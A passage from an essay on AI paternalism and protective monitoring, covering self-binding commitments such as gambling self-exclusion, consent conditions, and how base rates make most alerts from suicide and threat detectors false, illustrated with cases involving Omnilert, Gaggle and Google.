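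### When protection depends on candour

Protective monitoring works only if people keep confiding in the system. An earlier paper, also called *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), analysed chats that users had donated. Among the conversations in which people revealed most about themselves, 60.8% included emotional distress and 18.0% included suicidal thoughts. People may stop writing about such things if they learn that the system could alert someone.

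Monitoring can reach fewer people once users know about it. Suppose 100 users have suicidal thoughts, 60 of them tell a chatbot, and a monitoring system they don't know about detects half of those 60. A trained person can then contact 30 users. If learning about the system makes 20 of the 60 stop mentioning their thoughts, the system detects only 20 of the remaining 40. It now reaches 10 fewer people, and 20 have lost somewhere to talk. Monitoring might still do more good than harm if being contacted helps people a lot. But if the people who stopped talking were those in most danger, counting people would understate the harm.

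Hiding the monitoring isn't a reliable solution. The surveillance that Snowden revealed had started before June 2013, but the readers Penney studied changed their behaviour only when it became news. A company that hid its monitoring could lose its users' confidence just as suddenly, and would be deceiving them in the meantime. The people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed ranked openness about the limits of privacy second among seven qualities they wanted from AI, above emotional warmth.

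No study described here tests whether telling people about protective monitoring makes them confide less. Researchers could start by comparing notices about monitoring with the method Kwesi and colleagues used to compare privacy controls. They asked 354 American adults who regularly used chatbots for emotional support to imagine a new chatbot with a particular control and say how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot. Controls for deleting data increased willingness most, more than keeping all processing on the user's own device, which participants found harder to understand. But people's answers about an imaginary chatbot may not predict what they would do, because people who say they care about privacy often don't act accordingly.

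A better test would randomly assign users of a real chatbot to different notices. One group would see only the usual terms of service, while another would also see a prominent, accurate explanation of the same monitoring. Comparing the two would show the effect of knowing about it. Other groups could use systems that actually respond differently to worrying messages. One would show only crisis phone numbers, another would pass the messages to a trained reviewer, and a third would also let the reviewer contact a relative or the emergency services. If fear of action matters most, users should disclose least in the last group.

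Such a trial would need to be very large if it relied on chat records. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in that share in a single week, researchers would need about 235,000 users in each group. If they instead recruited people with recent suicidal thoughts, and 60% of them would normally tell the chatbot, about 270 in each group would be enough to detect a one-fifth fall.

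Chat records would also miss people who switched to another app or started using vaguer language. The researchers would need to ask participants, in a separate confidential questionnaire, about any suicidal thoughts and whom or what they had told. They should repeat the questions over several months, since Penney and Preibusch disagree about how long people hold back. The notice might have done participants good if fewer confided in the chatbot but more confided in a friend or a doctor. If fewer told anyone at all, the monitoring would have led some of the people it was meant to protect to keep their thoughts to themselves.

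## The case for accepting only what one has chosen and can leave

A middle position accepts guidance and monitoring by machines when the person concerned has asked for them, understands them and can end them. On this view, a watch may nag its owner about drinking wine, and even phone the owner's sister, if the owner set it up to do that and can turn it off. One attraction of this position is that people have less reason to hide from monitoring they asked for.

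Most AI oversight that people have chosen and can leave isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because they have consented to it. The hard cases arise when someone asks a machine to stop them from doing something later and then, when the time comes, orders it to let them do it.

### Tied to the mast

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths. He had his crew block their own ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, argues from this story that when a person's surroundings will predictably capture their judgment, refusing what they ask for in that state protects their agency. But Ulysses was unusually well placed to bind himself, because he knew exactly what the song would do to him, chose the ropes, and was free again once the ship had passed.

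Problem gamblers do something similar when they exclude themselves from gambling. Sweden has had a national register for this, Spelpaus, since 2019. Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, interviewed 15 of its users. A gambler signs up for a fixed period, during which every operator with a Swedish licence must turn them away and stop sending them advertisements. Nobody can cancel early. One 31-year-old man valued this because "you can't just change your mind" and "the brain will always find a way otherwise".

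People who ban themselves from gambling often find ways around the ban. Sweden's self-exclusion scheme, Spelpaus, doesn't cover foreign sites without a Swedish licence, and in three surveys that Tjernberg and colleagues cite, between 25% and 49% of gamblers said they had used unlicensed operators while excluded. But many people seem to benefit from such schemes. The review *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs* (2023) mentions a study in which 85% of people who excluded themselves gambled less or stopped. Some of them might have cut down without a ban, since people who sign up have already decided to change.

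Demand for self-exclusion is strong. Gamstop (2026), Britain's scheme for online gambling, reported in July 2026 that 614,738 people were on its register. More than half had picked the longest term, five years, although they could have picked six months.

Milder temptations may need weaker restraints. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a common problem with software that limits screen time. People dismiss the limit if they easily can, and if they can't, they get frustrated and abandon the software. Strict limits can also provoke reactance, the urge to resist what feels like a loss of freedom or to regain that freedom.

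The researchers built a YouTube app with two opening screens, one with a search box and the other full of recommendations. 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube tried the app for three weeks, spending one week with each screen and one with a version that let them switch between the two. The switchable version gave them a greater sense of agency, and they found it more satisfying and closer to their goals. So a commitment that people can drop at any moment may be enough to help them with distracting videos, though the trial was short and is weak evidence about gambling.

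### When the later self objects

A ban that nobody can cancel seems to break the middle position's rule that people must be able to end what they have chosen. Defenders of the position can reply that the rule allows for a delay. A gambler who signs up to Spelpaus for a month can leave after a month, having decided in advance to wait that long. But this doesn't explain why the gambler's earlier decision to sign up should have more authority than their present wish to bet.

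Psychiatrists have faced the same question since the 1970s. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, someone with a recurring mental illness consents in advance to hospital admission and treatment during a crisis, even if they refuse at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022), a German study, explains that patients draw up the directive with a member of the treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances it was meant for. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives, but German law doesn't.

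Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons 565 people with bipolar disorder, nearly all in Britain, gave for their views on these directives. Of these people, 82% supported the directives and 12% rejected them. Most supporters (89%) said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Among those who rejected the directives, 40% said their thinking when unwell was still valid, and 40% objected on principle, for instance because the directives might violate human rights.

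Only about 6% of the people on the charity mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by mentioning that some people think the directives are a good idea. The answers also came mostly from one side of the dispute, since people in the middle of a severe episode are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

The middle position accommodates this disagreement well, because a directive binds only those who sign one, and someone who trusts their own judgment when unwell can decline. But it still requires a decision about when the crisis has begun. Gergel and colleagues report that the main worry about directives is how to be sure, when doctors step in early, that a person has lost the capacity to decide. A machine that enforced a directive would face the same problem, and after a false alarm it could override someone who was well and had changed their mind.

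London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, help explain what an advance request adds. In their example, a man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train, and his friend drags him off it. They think paternalism towards a competent adult is justified only under four conditions:

- the helper knows what the person would choose on reflection, given their own values;
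- the person is ignorant of a fact that would change their choice;
- there is no chance to tell them;
- the burden on them doesn't outweigh the risk.

The friend on the platform meets all four conditions. A friend who blocked a gambler's account without asking would probably not, because the gambler may already know the odds. An earlier request from the gambler makes up for this, because the gambler has then said which of their conflicting wishes matters more and nobody else has to guess.

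However, the earlier request shouldn't always take priority. Suppose the wine drinker tells a shopping agent in January to refuse all orders for wine until the end of the year. In June, while sober, she wants to buy a case for her sister's wedding. Her January request was meant to stop her drinking alone in the evenings, so refusing this order wouldn't serve its purpose. The gambler's case is different because he foresaw, when he signed up, that he would plead to place one more bet. An advance request therefore has the most authority over the situations and objections that the person had in mind when making it.

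This is also a reason to keep such commitments short or easy to review, because people are less likely to foresee what their lives will be like in five years. The table shows how several arrangements end.

| Arrangement | What it blocks | Ending it early | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses's ropes | Steering towards the Sirens | Impossible | When the ship has passed |
| Spelpaus | Gambling with licensed operators | Impossible | After one, three or six months; a twelve-month ban then continues until the gambler cancels it |
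| Self-binding directive | Refusing treatment in a crisis | Impossible during that crisis | When the crisis is over |
| Switchable YouTube app | Recommendations on the opening screen | Possible at any moment | Whenever the user likes |

Britain's online scheme resembles the twelve-month Swedish ban. According to the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, an exclusion can continue for seven years after the minimum term unless the person chooses to remove it. This is a sensible compromise because people can leave once the term is over, but the end of the term does not by itself let them gamble again.

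*Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes a much shorter commitment. An online learning platform let learners in only during study windows they had booked, and 87.5% of bookings were for the same day. The paper calls the scheme deliberately paternalistic, but argues that it intrudes less because learners chose their windows, renewed the commitment daily and could study whatever they liked once inside. It does not establish how the scheme would affect motivation beyond its 25 days.

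### What valid consent requires

For people who hold the middle position, ticking a consent box is not enough. In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) considered what would happen when people lived among computers built into everyday objects. They coined the term for machines that act on their own and "cannot be overruled by object owners", in a definition quoted by Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007) in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*. As a remedy, they proposed a general "right for the last word". People who hold the middle position usually also require opting in, visible operation, limits on who is told, and a way to contest what the system does.

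Without an opt-in, a company can treat silence as agreement. Blockchain Commons' *technology paternalism*, a commentary on a 2026 article by Martina Kolpondinos, gives the example of products that display a "quick setup" prominently and bury the "advanced" settings. Someone who taps through the quick setup has technically agreed to whatever it turns on. Even a deliberate choice can be less free than it looks. In Sweden, people must exclude themselves from gambling before they apply for debt relief, and one person interviewed by Tjernberg and colleagues missed out on relief because they hadn't excluded themselves for a year. Consent should also be specific, since someone who wants reminders about wine may not want calls to a doctor.

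People need to be able to see that a system is operating, because they can't end something they don't know about. The blog post *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* (2008) quotes Spiekermann and Pallas on the difficulty that control takes attention, while designers wanted ubiquitous computers to disappear into the background. Since a watch that announced every heartbeat would be unbearable, it could measure quietly, tell the wearer whenever it was about to act on a measurement, and keep a record the wearer could read. Some companies may be unable to provide such a record, since 84% of organizations doubt that they can audit their AI agents, according to Blockchain Commons.

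The same blog post describes a hypothetical system that alerts the emergency services because a grandmother hasn't opened her fridge for two weeks, when she has gone to visit her grandson. If she could choose whom the system contacted first, as adults can with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, she might have named her grandson, who could have cleared up the mistake before the emergency services were called. Fear of exposure can also put people off asking for help, and *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs* lists a lack of privacy and confidentiality among the barriers to self-exclusion from gambling.

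If the grandmother could only cancel the alarm, it would go off again on her next holiday. To prevent that, she needs a way to contest the rule behind it with someone who has the power to change it. Kolpondinos points out that this is especially difficult with safety measures, because people who question restrictions meant to protect them risk "appearing irresponsible" (quoted in *Kolpondinos (2026) Technology Paternalism*, Garden Patch's notes on her article).

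Without the right to the last word, a user could know everything about a system, complain about it and still have to obey it. Spiekermann and Pallas wanted designers to consider any exception to this right very carefully. One plausible exception, which Mill's harm principle would allow, is a car that won't start for a drunk driver. A gambling ban that the gambler asked for may not be an exception, because the gambler exercised the right in advance.

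### Who decides what is good for the user

These conditions govern how a machine may help but not what it should aim for. *Positive Alignment* argues that users and communities should choose the goals. It contrasts "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to help them act on their deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those goals for them. Some users might want a system that just follows instructions, while others might want one that holds them to their long-term plans. The paper, whose contributors include staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that any attempt to define the good life centrally will become paternalistic or authoritarian.

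They propose a market in which independent groups would sell different sets of values to run on top of the same AI models. A user could install a module that favours free speech, for example, and a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. This would give people alternatives to the developer's idea of a good life, but it wouldn't guarantee that they had chosen for themselves. The homeschooled child wouldn't have chosen the package, and consent by relatives has its own problems.

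A more radical idea is to build helpers that take no view of what is good and try only to keep people's options open. Some AI researchers measure this as "empowerment", roughly how much a person's choice of action affects what happens next. A person has no empowerment if all their actions lead to the same result, and a lot if they can bring about many different results. The helper wouldn't need to know which result the person wanted.

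This kind of neutrality fails when someone wants to use up an option. When researchers had such an autopilot share control with a human pilot, it kept hovering while the pilot tried to land if its preference for open options was too strong. A helper with that preference would also have refused to tie Ulysses to the mast, even though he asked for it. A helper also has to decide which options matter before it can count them. Opening a bottle of wine lets its owner drink it tonight but stops them from giving it away next week. A helper might even increase the options someone thinks they have by giving them false beliefs about what they can do.

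A helper needs some view of what matters, and under the middle position the user supplies it. Even that isn't neutral, because it assumes that directing one's own life matters more than, say, obeying one's parents or a religious authority. *Positive Alignment* concedes that some cultures reject individual agency as a value and that nobody can design these systems from "a view from nowhere". Under the middle position, people can still follow a religious authority's advice, as long as they choose to and can stop.

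### When leaving is only nominal

Many people can't realistically leave a service that their employer, bank or doctor expects them to use. Kolpondinos notes that people build up credentials, reputations and relationships inside a company's system and lose them if they switch. The company could use an exit button on such a system as an excuse, even though users would have no real choice about staying.

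People could opt out of guidance without leaving the service. A bank could let customers turn off its spending warnings and keep their accounts, and an insurer could offer the same cover to people who don't wear its watch. Laws can also make it easier to leave the service itself. According to Garden Patch, the EU Data Act has included rules to help people switch services since September 2025. If a company makes its service conditional on accepting guidance, and people can't do without the service, their consent should count as invalid under the middle position.

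Kinder and colleagues add that people who can't leave aren't always powerless. In British road maintenance, they found that managers and workers both used the language of health and safety to pursue their own aims. A manager might see a van's tracking system as a safety measure, while a driver might see it as an instrument of control, a toy or a status symbol. Workers can sometimes use the records to their own advantage, but this is a poor substitute for being able to refuse, because it depends on how much power they already have.

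### Wishes that the system has shaped

A machine that talks to someone every day can influence what they want, including whether they want to keep using it. This is the drift McCord fears, since a drinker who has come to judge her evenings by the watch will probably renew her agreement with it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes the problem as how to preserve self-determination in relationships that repeatedly shape our preferences, and notes that legitimate changes of preference are hard to tell from undue influence.

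The defenders' best reply is that parents, friends and advertisers shape wishes too, so consent can require a fair chance to reconsider but not wishes that nobody has influenced. For example, the drinker's agreement could lapse once a year, and she could spend a month without the watch before deciding whether to renew. She should also learn how the watch's advice has changed and who profits from it, preferably from a source other than the seller. If she renews after that, she has better grounds for trusting her decision.

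This reply only partly succeeds. A month may be too short to undo years of influence, and a recovering gambler can't safely lift a ban for a month. The objection is strongest against companions and general assistants that influence many parts of a person's life, and much weaker against a gambling ban, which blocks one activity and involves no conversation.

### People who never opt in

The people in most danger may be the least likely to ask for help. *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs* reports that gamblers who hadn't excluded themselves thought self-exclusion might help some people but not them. Signing up may also work less well for those with the worst problems. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (2023) mentions a possible link between breaking a ban and greater distress and need for treatment.

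Some countries therefore don't rely only on gamblers who volunteer to be excluded. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* (2023) explains that some programmes also exclude people when an operator or a relative thinks they have a gambling problem. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (2024) notes that this can happen without the gambler's agreement. A defender of the middle position could accept forced exclusion when a gambler is spending money their family needs for rent, because that harms others, but not when the gambler is losing only their own money.

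The first reply is that voluntary schemes can reach more people than the objection suggests. Spelpaus has about 110,000 people on its register, roughly 1% of Sweden's population, and researchers estimate that 1% to 2% of Swedes have at least a moderate risk of gambling problems. The two groups don't match exactly, since people without a problem also sign up. But fewer than 1,000 people a year are diagnosed with gambling disorder in Sweden, so the register reaches far more people than diagnosis does.

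Low awareness and little publicity also keep people away, and a service can address both without forcing anyone. It could ask every user, while they are calm, whether they would want help in a crisis and whom it should contact. It would have to accept "no" as readily as "yes", and ask again later in case they change their minds. Soft paternalism could cover emergencies in which a person can't answer, such as fainting in the bath.

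Even so, some people who understand the offer will refuse it and come to serious harm that the machine could have prevented. Hard paternalists such as Conly would count this as a decisive failure of the middle position. Its defenders have to accept these harms, because if the system overrode these refusals, no one else could rely on theirs being respected.

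## Whether a machine can read ordinary behaviour correctly

Most of the arguments so far depend on the machine being right about what someone is doing and why. A choice engine has to distinguish present bias from a real preference, such as a taste for comfortable seats, and a system that enforces a self-binding directive has to distinguish a crisis from a change of mind. Even someone who asks her watch to phone her sister wants it to call only when she is really in trouble.

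### Staying in bed until two

Suppose a smartwatch records that its wearer stayed in bed until two in the afternoon. The table gives some possible explanations and the context that would point to each.

| Explanation | Cause for concern? | Context that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| They work nights | No | The same hours after every shift |
| They were out late | No | A party in the calendar, and normal hours the next day |
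| They like reading in bed | No | A book on the bed, or their own answer |
| They have flu | A little | A fever and cancelled plans |
| They are depressed | Yes | Weeks of similar days, missed meals, no interest in friends |
| They are too ill to get up | Yes, urgently | No answer when somebody calls |

The watch would record the hours and perhaps the fever, but not the book or the missed meals. Clinicians assessing suicide risk have a similar problem, though they have more information. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) explains that they combine what a patient says with the patient's history and circumstances, such as isolation or legal trouble. Earlier suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable signs of future risk, but most AI systems have no access to that history. Risk can also rise and fall within a single conversation.

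A system that infers from a watch that its wearer spent the morning in bed makes a mistake of fact if the wearer went to work and left the watch under the duvet. It makes a mistake of motive if it takes a night nurse's sleep for depression. It makes a mistake of value if it correctly infers that a retired teacher stays in bed because she enjoys reading there, but treats this as a problem to solve.

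Better sensors would prevent many mistakes of fact. The system needs more context to avoid mistakes of motive, or it can ask. These remedies don't help much with mistakes of value, because the teacher and the system agree about what she is doing and why. Conly might deny that the system had made a mistake if so much time in bed was ruining the teacher's health.

### Inferring motives from screenshots

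Some current systems have far more context than a watch does. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built software at Stanford that infers people's motives from what they do on their computers. It works in three steps:

1. The software takes screenshots as a person types and clicks, and a language model turns them into factual observations about what the person did.
2. A more capable model looks for observations from the same day that conflict or form a pattern, and suggests a motive behind each group.
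3. The model then does the same with the daily motives, to find those that last beyond a single day.

One observation can belong to several groups, so the software can interpret the same act in more than one way. In the paper's example, juggling administrative tasks suggests that someone takes on too much if they have also volunteered for extra work in their lab, but it suggests "productive procrastination" if they have left more important work unfinished.

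Nine people let the software record their screens for at least four days and then rated its statements about them from −3 to +3. The statements averaged 1.30 for accuracy, compared with 1.72 for statements from an existing system that mostly reports facts and habits. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though a study of nine people could easily miss a real one. The software's statements scored higher for revealing something important about the person, at 1.17 compared with −0.37 for the existing system.

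The researchers also gave the inferred motives to an AI agent called Dawn. When someone had to write a report, an ordinary agent offered an outline. Using the inference that this person switched between websites to cope with difficult work, Dawn offered to split the report into small tasks with breaks. Twelve other participants rated Dawn's suggestions 4.60 out of 7 for meeting their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the ordinary agent's. They found both equally useful in the moment.

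These results give some support to Sunstein's hope that machines could learn what individuals need. But users' ratings test some statements better than others. People can say whether they cooked last night, but they are less reliable about their hidden motives, and many accept vague descriptions of their character, as readers of horoscopes do. One participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the software's conclusions. The conclusion may have been perceptive, but a mistaken one could also have persuaded the participant.

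Some of the errors were about motive. The software inferred that one woman browsed social media and booked personal appointments when she felt pressure at work, but this read too much into habits she barely noticed. It had observed another participant only during her spring break, so its statements fitted that week but not her usual life. A third participant called some of the statements "dramatized". Newer, stronger models would probably make fewer crude mistakes, but they would still be limited to what appeared on the screen.

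The clearest mistake about value concerned a man who often cooked with friends. He agreed with the software's inference that this competed with his research. The software also implied that the competition was bad for him, which he rejected only after asking himself, "do I have a problem?" This is a small example of the influence McCord fears, since a machine's confident judgment made someone doubt a part of his life that he was happy with.

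Zhao and colleagues also worry that people will feel uncomfortable about being "perceived" by an AI, especially when its inferences sound critical. They want future systems to take account of when it is appropriate to make an inference. Greater accuracy might make the discomfort worse, because a correct guess about why you are avoiding your thesis is harder to laugh off than a wrong one. Hiding the inference would spare the user's feelings, but if the system still acted on it, the user could not correct it.

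### Why most alerts about a rare danger can be wrong

A mistaken alert to a relative or the police can do a lot of harm, unlike a misjudged remark about cooking. When a danger is rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones, because far more people are safe than in danger.

Imagine a service with 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. A detector catches 95% of them. The table shows what happens if it also wrongly flags 1% or 0.1% of the other 998,500 users. These error rates are invented.

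| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| People at risk whom the detector misses | 75 | 75 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 12%, or about one in eight | 59% |

A company could make the same detector look much better by testing it on 500 people at risk and 500 who were not. The version with a 1% false-alarm rate would then give 475 true alarms and 5 false ones, and the company could report that 99% of alerts were right. The improvement would come entirely from the higher proportion of people at risk in the test.

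The 0.15% matches a weekly figure in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), but that figure counts users who write about suicidal plans or intentions, not users who are at risk. It misses people in danger who never mention it and may include people who are not in danger. OpenAI warns that its estimate may change significantly as its methods improve. If half as many people were at risk and the error rate stayed at 1%, about one alert in 15 would be right.

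OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares detecting them to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

False alarms would also add up, because the figure is weekly. If the detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of safe users every week, about 41% of them would be flagged at least once within a year. Real errors wouldn't be random, so the total would be lower, but some people, such as crime novelists, might be flagged again and again.

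The invented detector is much better than those that researchers have tested for forecasting suicide and self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies, most of which used health records. The algorithms correctly flagged 45% to 82% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm, and wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of everyone else. Even with the best figure from each range, only about one in 42 of the imaginary service's alerts would be right. Spittal, Guo and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening people or deciding who should get treatment.

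A chatbot's task is easier in one respect, because it may have someone's own description of what they are planning now, whereas the algorithms in the review had to predict what patients would do, often months ahead. So the review doesn't show that chatbots are equally inaccurate, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence that they do better.

The accuracy of alerts also depends on who is being monitored. Spittal and colleagues considered a hypothetical algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag someone who will come to harm as someone who won't. If it were used to predict suicide in the general population over a year, 0.1% of its alerts would be right, compared with 66% if it were used to predict further self-harm among patients leaving hospital after harming themselves. This gives some practical support to the middle position. People who ask for monitoring because they have been through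 a crisis are probably at higher risk than the average user, so alerts about them are more likely to be right.

Whether one correct alert in eight is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If the chatbot only shows a crisis line's phone number, seven people see a number they don't need, which seems a minor inconvenience if it means reaching the eighth. If the police come to the door, seven people who were in no danger have to explain themselves to an officer.

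### A bag of crisps, a joke and a father's photographs

On 20 October 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. A camera system called Omnilert flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) shows the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. But at 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local station, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. According to The Baltimore Banner, police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found an empty crisp packet.

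The software made a factual mistake, and people corrected it within two minutes. The search happened because the correction didn't reach everyone who had seen the alert. A state inspector general later found that the position of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, and that anyone zooming in on the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that, the month after the search, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had stopped him.

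School software that reads what students write also misjudges motives. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a thirteen-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle, a program that monitors school accounts, flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

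In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nothing to worry about, including over 200 from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Roughly one alert in three concerned something real, a higher share than the invented detector's one in eight. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, but that figure doesn't show how many of those students needed to be hospitalized.

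An older case shows how hard a false alarm can be to undo. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed an infection in his toddler's groin to keep track of it, and a nurse then asked the family to send pictures for the doctor. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child abuse. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reports that he lost his phone number and more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. Police obtained the contents of his account and concluded that "no crime occurred". Google refused to restore the account even after he sent the police report, and it also cited a home video that he could no longer view.

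The Omnilert and Google systems exist mainly to protect other people, so Mill's harm principle could allow them. Gaggle is closer to paternalism, since it also looks for signs that students might hurt themselves. With both kinds of system, these errors harmed people who had threatened nobody.

### Whether reviewers and better models would fix it

Companies that run such systems reply that people check the alerts and that the technology keeps improving. Suppose reviewers in the imaginary service pass on 95% of the true alarms and dismiss 95% of the false ones. At the 1% error rate, they would pass on about 1,354 true alarms and 499 false ones, so 73% of the alerts that reached a relative or the police would be right. But strangers would read the private messages of nearly 10,000 people who were in no danger, and 71 more people at risk would go without help.

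That calculation assumes that reviewers usually notice the machine's mistakes, but they may not if they have the same evidence as the machine. Omnilert's monitoring team reviewed the image of Allen and passed it to the school district as a likely gun. Jasper (2022) writes in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that trained staff at Google confirm every newly flagged image before the company reports it. In the father's case, Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness. The law professor Kate Klonick told The New York Times that it is hard to account for things a photo doesn't show, such as the intentions of the person who took it.

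Urgency can also bias reviewers towards raising the alarm. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes a Florida school where a student in a military costume held a clarinet like a rifle. Software from ZeroEyes flagged the clarinet, trained staff approved the alert, and the school went into lockdown. One of the company's founders denied that this was an error, saying it was better to send the police than not to. He has a point about a possible gunman, when seconds may count, but his reasoning is much weaker for a wine drinker or someone asleep at noon, where a reviewer usually has time to ask.

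Asking is often the best way to find out about motives. In Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, alerts go only to a security team, which can send a principal the student's picture, ask who it is and phone the parents. The district's safety director told The Baltimore Banner that the district had had no false positives. A chatbot can ask its user directly, and OpenAI's Trusted Contact adds human review before anyone outside the company hears of a concern. But someone in danger may lie when asked, particularly if they fear the consequences of an honest answer.

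Better models could use context that a single message lacks. Someone who asks which garden plants are poisonous may be worried about a dog or thinking of suicide, and their earlier messages may show which. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% across several conversations. Training the model to use context improved them by 50% within long single conversations.

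Those tests imitated high-risk conversations, so they measure how well the model responds to real danger, not how often it raises false alarms. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries. This is mild evidence that the model doesn't overreact often, but it isn't a false-alarm rate. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors, which could affect later conversations. Using more context also means keeping more information about everyone, including people who were never in danger, so more accurate protection may reduce their privacy.

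### The error rates that companies would need to publish

With the right figures, outsiders could judge how much reviewers and better models help. A company would need to publish at least these, from real use and not only from tests:

- how many people it monitored and how many alerts it raised;
- what share of the people who were not in danger it flagged;
- what share of the people in danger it missed;
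- what share of alerts were right, before and after human review;
- how many mistaken alerts reached a relative, a hospital or the police, and how many the company later corrected.

Published error rates should also be broken down by group. The inspector general found no bias in the Omnilert alert, since the software doesn't consider race. Allen's grandfather still thinks race played a part, and he questioned whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen, who is Black, and his teammates had been white. To test that, the district would need to publish these rates for its staff as well as for the software.

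The table shows how far the public figures fall short.

| System | Some of what the public has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gaggle in Lawrence, from Lurye | Over 1,200 alerts, almost two-thirds about nothing serious | How many dangers it missed |
| Omnilert in Baltimore County, from The Baltimore Banner | Thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required calling the police | An exact count, and how many guns it missed |
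| ZeroEyes, from The Washington Post | Over 1,000 weapons detected in three years | How many false alarms it raised |
| Google's image scanning, from Jasper | About 270,000 accounts suspended in half a year, and an "extremely low" false positive rate | The rate itself |
| ChatGPT's safety summaries, from OpenAI | Improvements in the company's own tests | False alarms and missed dangers in real use |

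Even the figures for Lawrence are public only because journalists requested the district's records. Results for another system suggest why such figures are more useful than reassurances. According to EFF, a digital rights group, 75 LinkedIn accounts were reported to European authorities in the second half of 2021 over files that matched known abuse images. When people checked the accounts, they confirmed abuse material in only 31.

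Missed dangers are harder to count than false alarms, because nobody reviews a conversation that the system didn't flag. In the imaginary service, the detector would miss 75 people at risk among the nearly 989,000 it didn't flag, so reviewers picking unflagged users at random would have to check about 13,000 to find one. A company could instead ask a sample of volunteers about their mental health in a confidential survey and compare their answers with its alerts. Without a check like this, it could make its false-alarm rate look excellent by flagging hardly anyone. That would be particularly dangerous when parents take the absence of an alert as a sign that their child is safe.

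Error rates also depend on what a company counts as danger. If the maker of the smartwatch decided that drinking wine three evenings in a row was dangerous, every alert about it would count as correct, even when the wearer was enjoying a holiday.

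## What experiments show about accepting guidance and overruling by machines

People might resist a machine even if it read their behaviour perfectly. Researchers mostly study this by describing machines that steer, insist or use force and asking people how acceptable that is. Some of the reactions have little to do with machines, because people also have views about being steered by governments, doctors and nurses.

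### Nudges that Americans accept and reject

Sunstein surveyed Americans about 34 nudges a government might use. Majorities backed 22 realistic ones, including calorie labels, graphic warnings on cigarette packets and automatic enrolment in savings plans. Majorities rejected 12 hypothetical ones, including registering voters as Democrats unless they opted out and showing cinema audiences subliminal messages against smoking and overeating.

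People accepted a nudge if its purpose seemed legitimate and it suited the interests and values of most of those affected. They objected if officials seemed to be favouring their own party or religion, or if someone who wasn't paying attention could lose money or end up with a choice they would never have made. The subliminal messages had a healthy purpose, but they worked without the audience noticing. Many of the rejected nudges let people opt out, so that freedom didn't distinguish them from the accepted ones.

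By this standard, a recommendation engine that directs someone who drives a lot to the car with the lowest running costs would probably be popular, and one that favours its owner's unsold stock probably would not. But Sunstein's respondents were judging governments, and they might judge a machine differently even if it did the same thing.

### A nurse with orders to use force

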